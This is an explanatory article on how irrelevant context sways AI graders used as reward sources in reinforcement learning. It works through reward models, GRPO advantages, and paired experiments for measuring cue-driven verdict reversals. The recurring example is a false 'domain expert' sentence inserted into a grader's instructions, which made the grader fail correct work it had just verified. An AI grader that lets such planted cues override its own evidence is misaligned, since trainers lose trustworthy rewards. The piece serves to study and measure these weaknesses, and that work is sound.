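# Inconsistent Training Signals from Graders Swayed by Irrelevant Context

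## How a grader's verdict becomes a training signal

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on judgments of its answers. The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, produces an answer. A grader, also called a verifier or a judge, issues a verdict on that answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The method depends on the grader applying a stated standard, called the criterion. Sometimes the verdict depends on something else, such as a remark about who has already looked at the work, so the same material can pass on one occasion and fail on another.

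*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one false sentence reversed a grader's verdict. An AI agent had to add 200 customer records to a database table, following rules about how to number them and which fields to leave empty, and it did so correctly. The researchers gave the finished database and the full log of the agent's work to a grader, a language model that could run its own queries. The grader counted the rows, checked the fields, looked at a few individual records and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. For a second run, the researchers added a sentence to the grader's instructions falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and verified that the agent had definitely not succeeded. The grader ran the same checks, found the same 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then wrote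 "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7. In the wider experiment, a note of this kind overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues studied evaluation and trained no model on these verdicts, but similar graders also supply rewards in training. In that setting, the first verdict would tend to push the agent towards this way of doing the migration, and the second would tend to push it away. The strength of each push depends on the form of the verdict and on the calculation that turns it into an update.

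### Graders and their verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with human graders, who typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that this format is so common that many researchers treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from human preferences. Their formal description of feedback also includes the grader's state, such as how much the person knows and how tired they are, so in their account a label depends on more than the two answers.

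People cannot read every answer that a policy produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to a sample of human choices and use it to grade the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The number means only that higher-scoring answers are rated as better.

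A general-purpose language model can also do the rater's job directly if given instructions in a prompt. Lambert reprints an influential template in which the grader chooses the better of two answers by replying A or B, or C for a tie. The template includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that its designers did not expect a model to do so unprompted.

For open-ended tasks developers often write a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one prompt, and ask the language model whether the answer meets each of them. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on such rubrics as increasingly the default recipe for this kind of task. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out how the separate decisions become one reward:

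reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe a fault carry negative weights. Suppose a rubric has two merits, with weights 5 and 3, and one fault with weight −2. An answer with both merits and no fault earns 8/8 = 1. If the grader reverses its decision on the first merit alone, the reward drops to 3/8, or about 0.38. Reversing one criterion can therefore cause most of the loss in reward that reversing the whole verdict would cause, and the size of the loss depends on that criterion's weight.

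Finally, the grader can be a program that compares an answer with a reference, runs code against tests or checks a formal proof. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature that the company is withdrawing, covers string comparisons that return 0 or 1, prompted models that return a score, arbitrary Python code, and formulas that combine several of these into one grade. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this sort of training, favours programs partly because a program returns the same score every time. But a repeatable score can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a checker that matches strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers even though they are equal, and such a checker will repeat the error on every run.

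A grader's verdict is a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. A score can serve directly as a reward, and so can a pass or fail once it is written as 1 or 0. A preference cannot be used directly as a reward because it ranks two answers without giving either a value.

### From preferences to a reward model

The standard way to get values out of rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

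P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences more probable, by reducing a loss of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each labelled pair. The derivative of this loss determines how strongly a label changes the gap between the two scores. Its size is 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice, so it is 0.5 when the scores are equal. Once the model favours A by two points, another label for A has a strength of only 0.12, while a label for B has a strength of 0.88 in the opposite direction. A label that reverses this learned preference therefore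 has about seven times as much effect, in that one step, as another label that agrees with it.

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes new answers and the reward model grades them. Lambert simplifies the resulting update to the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the answer more likely, and the second is a number for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Human preferences therefore reach the policy indirectly, through a reward model that has generalised from them to answers no person has seen. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the same labelled pairs.

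### Rewards compared within a group

Where the grader can score every answer as it comes, there is no need for pairs. The question is then what counts as a good reward, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced and which it used for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), answers it by comparison. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

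advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage takes the place of the "how good" number in the update. Take a group of four answers, of which the grader passes two and fails two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two passes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. (The exact figure depends on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.87 here.)

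Since every advantage depends on the whole group, one changed verdict alters all four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

In the second row, the grader has reversed its verdict on the second answer, whose value falls from +1 to −0.58. The one answer that still passes gets a higher value, and the two that fail in both rows get a smaller penalty.

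The last two rows matter more for graders that a stray remark can sway. When all four answers are correct and the grader passes them all, the advantages are zero and the policy correctly learns nothing from the prompt. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the grader fails one of the four for a reason unrelated to its content, the policy gets a strong training signal when it should get none, and the wrongly failed answer has the largest advantage in magnitude. For a lone failure in a group of size G, the advantage is −√(G − 1), so in a group of eight it would be −2.65. This growth comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division, but a lone failure in a group of four still gets a negative advantage, −0.75, even though the answer is correct.

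Comparing answers within a group also offers some protection. If something in the grader's instructions lowers every score in the group by the same amount, the mean falls by that amount too and the advantages don't change. This protection fails if the shift is uneven or if a threshold turns scores into passes and failures. For example, if the pass mark is 4 and every score falls by 0.7, an answer that scored 4.8 still passes, but one that scored 4.5 now fails. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models rated fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a randomly chosen low "prior score". The ratings of one model, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, fell by 0.7 points on average, and its share of passes fell by 22 percentage points.

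### Contradictory verdicts and wrong verdicts

A training signal is contradictory when one update raises the probability of some content and another lowers it, although the two cases do not differ in any way relevant to the criterion. The migration is an example. The task, the database and the standard were the same in both runs, and a sentence about an expert's opinion has no bearing on whether a migration is complete. The agent also could not have done anything about the sentence, because it was in the grader's instructions and the agent had already finished its work.

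The sign of an answer's advantage can change even when the grader is consistent. Under GRPO, an answer with a reward of 0.6 gets a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.4 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.8. Identifying a contradiction therefore requires comparing the grader's verdicts with the other answers held fixed. With pass-or-fail rewards, a change of sign does mean that the verdict changed, because a pass never receives a negative advantage and a failure never receives a positive one.

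Contradiction is a different property from error, which has standard terms. A false positive is a verdict that passes an answer that doesn't meet the criterion, and a false negative is one that fails an answer that does. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability of a pass among answers that deserve to fail, and the false negative rate as the probability of a failure among answers that deserve to pass. They add that the designer chooses what makes an answer deserve to pass. Passing a right answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if only the final result counts, but a false positive if the reasoning counts as well.

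The failed migration was a false negative. A note claiming that an expert had found everything in order could likewise cause a false positive, where flawed work passes. Training moves the policy towards the content of a false positive and away from the content of a false negative, at least when the verdicts in a group are mixed. How much of this effect lasts over a long training run depends on how the errors are distributed.

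When a grader both passes and fails the same material under the same criterion, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. Telling which one requires outside knowledge, but seeing that they conflict does not, so contradictions are easier to detect than errors. Contradictions can also occur where there may be no correct label, as with a preference between two poems. A rater who picks the first poem on Monday and the second on Tuesday has still issued two labels that push the same scores in opposite directions. Errors can also occur without contradiction. A program with a wrong answer key will fail every correct answer, and these false negatives will never contradict one another.

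## When two pieces of material are the same and a cue is irrelevant

Any two gradings differ in some way, and whether a difference should affect the verdict depends on the criterion. In the database migration, the gradings differed by one sentence in the grader's instructions, and the two verdicts contradict each other only if that sentence should not have counted. Two pieces of material are substantively identical, relative to a criterion, when they are the same in everything relevant to that criterion, even if their wording, layout or surroundings differ.

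### A definition of irrelevance

Let X be everything about the case that the criterion makes relevant, Z some further feature of the material or its surroundings, and Y the correct verdict, which may differ from the one the grader gives. Z is an irrelevant cue if, for someone who already knows X, learning Z does not change the probability that a given verdict is correct:

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X)

In this case, statisticians say that Y is conditionally independent of Z given X. In the migration, X is the task's rules and the finished database. These determine whether the work is complete, so the expert's sentence cannot make a pass less correct.

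The condition on X matters because an irrelevant cue can still predict the verdict well across many cases. Suppose careful programmers write more correct code and more comments. Programs with comments will then be correct more often than programs without them. But comments have no effect on what a program does, so deleting them from a correct program leaves it correct. A grader that relied on the association would do better than chance but would still fail some correct programs for lacking comments.

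Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the matching requirement on a model's output. They call a model counterfactually invariant to Z if its output would have been the same for any value of Z, with all else left fixed. For a grader, this means

verdict(X, z) = verdict(X, z′)

for all values z and z′ of the cue. Every cue-driven reversal violates this equation.

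It can be difficult to change an irrelevant cue and leave all else fixed. Suppose a model reads a product review and predicts how many shoppers will mark it as helpful. If tone is the irrelevant cue, replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. Comparing cheerful reviews with gloomy ones would therefore mix an irrelevant difference in tone with a relevant difference in detail. A proper test changes the tone of a single review and keeps its detail the same.

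Records of past verdicts cannot establish that a grader is invariant. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that every invariant model must show, and which pattern applies depends on the causal direction between the text and the label. If the correct label shapes the text, as a critic's opinion shapes a film review, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the cue Z among items that share a label. If the text leads to the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on it, the predictions must be independent of Z across all items, provided that selection into the sample did not depend on both the label and Z. A model that lacks the required pattern is not invariant, but a model can show the pattern and still respond to Z on individual items.

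### One change under two criteria

Suppose someone writes a correct ten-step recipe as a single paragraph. If the criterion is correctness, the layout is not part of X, and adding line breaks should not change the verdict. If the criterion is readability, the layout is part of X, and giving both versions the same score would probably be a mistake.

Whoever writes the criterion can also make a cue irrelevant by rule. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 English sentences, each with a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be literal or figurative. They gave each sentence to AI graders three times, with a picture of the literal meaning, with a picture of the figurative meaning, and with no picture. They required graders to label the phrase from the sentence alone, so no picture could change the correct label. In some earlier idiom datasets,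 the decision was about the picture itself, so a different picture could change the correct answer.

Whether a fact about a person is relevant also depends on the request. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in someone's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. For example, a person's sex doesn't affect how to reset a password, but it may matter for advice on medical screening.

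### Hard cases

When a grader compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which answer it prefers, so the letter it replies with should change. If the better answer moves from position A to position B, the reply should change from A to B. A grader that replies A both times has reversed its preference. Order is irrelevant to the choice under most criteria, although it would matter if the two texts were successive turns in a conversation.

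A paraphrase leaves the material substantively the same only if it preserves everything the criterion makes relevant, and someone has to check that it does. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy that graders apply to the behaviour of AI agents. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" leaves a rule as strict as before, but changing it to "should avoid" weakens the rule. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the force of the rules, their exceptions and the default decision. The researchers accepted a rewrite as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged, and 97% of the rewrites intended to be equivalent passed at the first attempt. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front remained debatable, because it keeps every rule intact but, as the researchers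 concede, may change which obligation stands out.

A stated purpose is harder to classify. Suppose a grader sees the same chemistry passage with and without a line saying that the reader is a teacher preparing a safety lesson. The line is irrelevant to whether the chemistry is accurate and to whether the passage has enough detail for someone to make a toxic gas. But it may be relevant to whether an assistant acted reasonably in writing the passage, because the stated purpose was part of the information the assistant had. If the criterion is only that the passage be "safe", it is unclear which of these the grader should judge. Some written policies are more specific. The policy used in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives content about self-harm low severity if it is news, academic work, statistics or a resource for victims,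 and high severity otherwise.

An author's name is irrelevant to whether a proof is valid, because validity depends only on the steps, but the name is relevant to whether an essay is a student's own work.

Finally, the same answer is equally accurate for a novice and an expert, but it may not be equally helpful to both. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to describe this difficulty. Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it should apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues suggest that many, perhaps most, of the preferences annotators record are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and annotators who do not know this have to guess. Agreement between annotators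 on such comparisons can be as low as about 65%.

Their remedy, context-aware preference modelling, has two steps: settle the context, and then judge the answers in that context. They show that the error in the result is no greater than the sum of the errors from the two steps. Let d be the true advantage of one answer over another in the actual context, e the model's estimate for that context, and g its estimate for the context it has guessed. Then

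|d − g| ≤ |d − e| + |e − g|

Suppose the user is a novice, for whom a simple answer is 2 points better than a technical one. The model would estimate this advantage at 1.5 if it were told the user is a novice, an error of 0.5. Without that information, it treats the user as an expert and estimates the advantage at −1, which adds 2.5 to the error. The total error is 3, and the model wrongly chooses the technical answer. Most of the error comes from treating the user as an expert, so telling the model who is asking would help more than improving its judgment.

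When X includes the reader, two opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers can both be correct. If someone removes the information about the reader from the training data, the verdicts contradict each other, because the same prompt and answers then have opposite labels.

### A reviewer's note as evidence

A serious objection to treating a reviewer's note as irrelevant is that the note is evidence. The argument is that the grader does not know the correct verdict and has to estimate it from what it has seen. Experts are right more often than wrong, so an expert is more likely to report failure when the work has failed than when it has succeeded. By Bayes' rule, such a report should lower the grader's estimate of the probability of success. If the estimate falls far enough, the verdict should change, and a grader that ignored the report would make more mistakes on average.

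The argument is sound when the grader's own check is inconclusive. Suppose that check gives a 60% probability that the work succeeded, and that the reviewer is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the grader's. The odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reviewer is nine times as likely to report failure if the work failed as if it succeeded, so a report of failure divides the odds by nine. This leaves odds of about 0.17, a probability of about 14%, so the grader should fail the work.

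The reply is that good evidence of the grader's own can make the note redundant. A forecast of rain is useful to someone in a windowless room, but it adds nothing for someone who is standing in the rain. The technical term is screening off. If E is the evidence that the grader has gathered, E screens off the note when

P(Y | E, Z) = P(Y | E)

This is the definition of an irrelevant cue with E in place of X. If the grader has examined and understood everything relevant to the criterion, then E includes X and the note adds nothing. The note is also redundant if the reviewer's opinion rests entirely on facts that the grader has seen and can interpret as well as the reviewer can.

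Nearly decisive evidence has nearly the same effect. If the grader in the example had been 99% confident, the note would have reduced the odds of success from 99:1 to 11:1, a probability of 92%, and the work should still have passed. In the migration, the grader went from 0.99 confidence in success to 0.7 confidence in failure. If these figures are read as probabilities, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 230. That would be reasonable only if the reviewer erred about once in 230 cases, and calling the reviewer a domain expert does not establish such accuracy. The grader had looked at only a few individual records, so an expert could have found a fault in the others, but the grader could have checked more of them to address that possibility.

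The reply fails when the grader cannot check the work for itself. A grader without access to the database would have only the agent's log and the note, and a weak model may be unable to follow even a complete proof. In such cases, a note from a reliable reviewer can properly change the verdict. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an automated system for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions, cites the view that tests of graders should measure selective trust as well as resistance.

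A reasonable change of verdict can still produce a contradictory training signal. If only one of two identical answers has a note beside it, the grader may be right to defer to the note, but the policy then receives opposite rewards for the same content.

Forensic scientists have debated a harder case, in which outside information would make an expert more accurate but the expert should perhaps ignore it anyway. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, imagine a fingerprint analyst who learns that a DNA test on the same weapon found no match. DNA tests are generally more reliable, so using the result would make the analyst's report more accurate. But suppose the prints alone narrowly suggest a match, and the DNA result persuades the analyst to report no match. The court then hears two reports of no match and treats them as independent, so it counts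 the DNA result twice and acquits a guilty suspect.

The principle that forensic scientists now widely accept would exclude the DNA result. In its probabilistic form, it lets an expert who is using evidence E to assess a hypothesis H consider further information I only if

P(E | H, I) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | not H, I) ≠ P(E | not H)

Information is relevant only if it changes how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, or if it were false. A warning that someone had smudged the print is relevant because it makes a poor match more likely even if the suspect left the print. The DNA result is irrelevant because it changes the probability that the suspect left the print, but not what the print would look like if they had. For a grader, a warning that the agent's log is incomplete is like the smudge warning, and an expert's opinion of the work is like the DNA result.

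*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (Kaye, 2015) adds that outside information makes a method hard to validate. If examiners who compare hairs also know other facts about the case, a study of their accuracy cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from comparing the hairs. Likewise, the measured accuracy of a grader that reads reviewers' notes would partly reflect the accuracy of the notes, and could fall if the notes became less reliable.

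Some forensic scientists still hold that task-irrelevant context can help an examiner. Thompson (2020) replies that this claim rests on a failure to define task relevance properly. Gebharter and Sikorski accept that such context sometimes improves accuracy but still support the principle. They object that the formula still permits double-counting under some causal arrangements, so they propose versions that refer to causes as well as probabilities.

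How far the forensic argument applies to training depends on how the verdict is used. If developers also add the reviewer's opinion to the reward separately, the reward counts that opinion twice when the grader has already deferred to it. If the verdict is the only input, the opinion isn't counted twice, but the difficulty with validation remains.

### Ignoring context that matters

A grader can also go wrong by keeping its verdict when something relevant has changed. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 language models as safety graders, ten general-purpose and three fine-tuned for the task. Each grader used a safety policy to classify a user's request as safe or unsafe. One test used 194 English prompts with slang or references from after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. The prompts were ambiguous to anyone who did not know the new meaning. "Learn Chinese", for example,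 is a taunt for underperforming athletes, implying that their next club may be in China. The graders saw each prompt without an explanation, with the correct explanation, and with an explanation from a different prompt.

Correct explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the grader flags.) GPT-OSS improved by 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. No grader changed its verdict on a prompt about "learn Chinese". In a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional expressions did not consistently help, probably because most of the graders already understood the expressions.

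Irrelevant explanations had almost no effect on the F1 scores of most graders in either set, but individual verdicts may still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Omar and colleagues found such cancellation when they added pictures to sentences and told 13 graders to ignore them. A picture that matched the meaning of the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Yet agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. An explanation of an unrelated word is also only a mild test of whether graders can ignore irrelevant context, because it contains no hint about the verdict, unlike the false expert note that reversed the verdict in the migration.

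The safety graders had more trouble when Alloula and colleagues changed the policy. One new version classed all content about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, and another classed even neutral mentions of sensitive topics as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the graders needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these versions, but they changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, which suggests they were mostly applying a notion of safety learned in training.

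Two further tests support this explanation. Most of the graders could follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could apply an unfamiliar definition. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. But the extra changes were not always correct. For the strictest policy, applied to multilingual prompts together with a model's replies, the neutral labels lowered the average accuracy over the two classes from 68.4% to 49.4%.

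Weng and colleagues found that graders responded much more to a different policy change. When they switched the wording from strict to lenient but kept the same risk categories, five graders changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A likely reason is that a lenient version of a familiar policy conflicts less with a model's training than a policy that reclassifies whole topics.

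Preferences between answers allow an even stricter test. Pitis and colleagues generated more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same two answers but different contexts, and the answer that is better under one context is worse under the other. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one context favouring nutritional and historical facts and the other favouring the economic impact on the food industry. A grader that ignored the context would be right exactly half the time. The models available in 2024 used the context, but not fully, and a small model that the researchers trained on such pairs did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the datasets they tested.

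A grader that passes everything is perfectly consistent, because no cue can change its verdict. But it is useless for training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from identical rewards. A grader that is always right must be consistent, since one of two opposite verdicts on the same content must be wrong, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. A grader can also be useful without being fully consistent, since one that is right 90% of the time and inconsistent on the rest is more useful than one that passes everything. Weng and colleagues therefore test both that verdicts stay the same when a rewrite preserves the policy's meaning and that they move in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.

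Psychology and ethics have their own versions of this requirement. In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on how the options are described. For example, a treatment may appeal more when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. This is usually regarded as an error because the two descriptions state the same fact, although researchers who study constructed preferences question whether people always have a settled preference to report. In ethics, the principle of treating like cases alike goes back to Aristotle. It does not specify which similarities matter, and a court could satisfy it by convicting every defendant. Researchers who study fair algorithms apply the principle to attributes such as sex and race. Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance to such an attribute is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which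 requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group.

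## Measuring cue-driven reversals apart from run-to-run variation

The two runs of the database migration cannot by themselves show that the false expert note caused the reversal, because language models sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. The grader's statement that it deferred to the expert is good evidence, but a model's explanation may leave out the cue that changed its verdict. A general method therefore has to compare the verdicts themselves and measure how often they change without a cue.

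### A paired experiment

The experimenter saves a set of items, each a task and an answer, so that every grading uses the same text. The grader judges each item several times without the cue and several times with it. In a third condition, a neutral sentence of about the same length replaces the cue. If the cue is "A domain expert has found that this work failed", the neutral sentence could be "The files for this task are in the project folder".

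Grading the same saved items with and without the cue rules out verdicts that differ because the policy wrote new answers or because one batch was more difficult than the other. Repeating the grading in each condition shows how often verdicts change by chance.

The neutral sentence tests whether the content of the cue matters. Any added text lengthens the prompt and shifts its other parts, and either change might alter a verdict. If the neutral sentence reverses as many verdicts as the expert's note, the grader is reacting to the extra text rather than the expert's opinion. The verdicts would still contradict each other, but training the grader to discount expert opinions would not help.

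Some practical problems can imitate a cue effect or hide one. Hosted models can change without notice, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity*, so the experimenter should alternate the conditions. A hosting service may also cache replies and reuse them for identical prompts, which makes a grader look more repeatable than it is. Norman and colleagues turned caching off. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one grader's replies contained no usable verdict because they reached the length limit too early. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated these failures. Counting such replies as failing grades would create false reversals, so they should be recorded separately.

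Testing the effect of answer order requires a slightly different design, because one answer always comes first. The experimenter compares verdicts when answer A comes first with verdicts when answer B comes first, and uses reruns within each order as the baseline. Both conditions contain the same words, so this experiment needs no neutral sentence.

### Flip rate and net shift

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, whatever the direction. The baseline flip rate is the share whose verdict differs between two runs on identical input. The net verdict shift is the change in the overall pass rate, so flips in opposite directions cancel.

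Suppose a grader judges 200 items twice without a cue and changes 12 verdicts, a baseline flip rate of 6%. When it judges the same items with the cue, 40 verdicts differ from the first run, a flip rate of 20%. Of these 40, 32 change from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. The net shift is (32 − 8)/200, or 12 percentage points towards failure.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, shows whether chance could plausibly produce such a shift. It uses only the verdicts that changed. If the cue had no effect, each of these would be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

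(32 − 8)² / (32 + 8) = 576/40 = 14.4

With a fair coin, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and it reaches 14.4 less than once in 5,000 experiments.

Now suppose that 20 of the 40 flips change a pass to a fail and the other 20 change a fail to a pass. The net shift and the McNemar statistic are both zero, but 20% of the items still have contradictory verdicts. If both verdicts entered training, the policy would receive opposite signals about the same 40 answers. An experimenter who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the cue was harmless. Omar and colleagues' experiment with pictures came close to this case.

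The same test can detect a cue effect with no net direction if it compares verdict changes on a plain rerun with verdict changes when the cue is added. The experimenter records both for each item. Suppose 12 items changed on the rerun and 40 changed with the cue, including 5 that changed both times. Then 7 changed only on the rerun and 35 changed only with the cue, so the statistic is (35 − 7)²/42, or about 18.7. If the cue had no effect, these two counts would be roughly equal, regardless of how many verdicts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

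Both versions of the test assume that items are independent, which is often false when many answers respond to the same question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found that 46 of a grader's 85 errors were on 3 of 13 questions. If flips cluster this way, 200 items contain less information than 200 independent ones, and the test overstates how certain the result is.

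### Why subtracting the baseline is only approximate

A cue can also change how much a verdict varies by chance. In the example, subtracting the 6% baseline from the 20% flip rate leaves 14 percentage points, which may not all be cue-driven reversals.

For one item, let p be the probability of a pass without the cue and q the probability with it. If runs are independent, two runs without the cue differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A run without the cue and a run with it differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves

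(q − p)(1 − 2p)

This equals the size of the change, |q − p|, only if the cue has no effect or the grader was certain to begin with (p is 0 or 1). In each row below, the cue changes the pass probability by 0.40.

| p, no cue | q, with cue | Baseline flip rate | Flip rate with cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
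| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

In the third row, the grader was equally likely to give either verdict without the cue and gave a consistent verdict with it, yet subtraction shows no effect. In the last row, the result is negative because the cue made an uncertain grader consistent.

The alternative is to estimate q − p for each item from repeated gradings. If an item passes 9 times out of 10 without the cue and 2 times out of 10 with it, the estimate is −0.7. When a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, q − p is also the change in the answer's expected reward. Averaging the estimated differences over all items gives the net shift. Averaging their absolute values measures the cue's effect regardless of direction, but chance inflates this average. With ten gradings per condition, an item whose pass probability is 0.5 with or without the cue will still show an absolute difference of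 about 0.18 on average.

Squaring the differences avoids this problem, provided the experimenter has also rerun the condition with the cue. The flip rate between conditions, minus the average of the two rerun flip rates, equals (q − p)² exactly. In the second row of the table, reruns flip 18% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, for an average of 34%. The flip rate between conditions is 50% too, and 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, which is 0.4². The other three rows give 0.16 as well. In the 200-item example, if reruns with the cue also flip 6% of verdicts, the 14% left after subtraction estimates the average squared change in pass probability, not the share of verdicts that the cue reversed.

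### How much verdicts vary on identical input

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable next piece, so identical input should give identical output, but the output of hosted models often varies anyway. Ayyagari ran four graders at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, ten times on each item. The graders compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on two standard sets of prompts, for 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2.

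The flip rates differed greatly between graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between two runs 0.13% of the time on Arena-Hard and 0.24% on AlpacaEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% on both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% and 9.7%. On a third set, MT-Bench, the graders scored single answers from 1 to 10, and these scores determined which of two models did better on a prompt. For opening questions, this result changed between runs 0.7% of the time with the most consistent grader and 14.7% with the least consistent. All these rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the service from reusing stored replies.

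The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other users' requests a server is processing at the time. Ayyagari offers this as a hypothesis but did not test it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives an overall flip rate of about 5%. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 9 (20%) differ if one run disagrees with the rest and 25 (56%) differ if the runs split evenly. The 39.6% falls between these, so the unstable comparisons were mostly close calls rather than steady verdicts with an occasional slip. A cue can presumably tip a close call more easily than a clear one. The baseline therefore has to come from the same items as the cue experiment,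 because easy items would make it too low.

Verdicts vary more when the temperature is above zero. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight graders three times each. They measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha differs from the percentage of stable verdicts because it accounts for the disagreement expected by chance. If half of all verdicts are passes, chance disagreement is 50%, and a flip rate of 6% gives an alpha of 0.88. If 95% of verdicts are passes, chance disagreement is 9.5%, and the same flip rate gives an alpha of 0.37.

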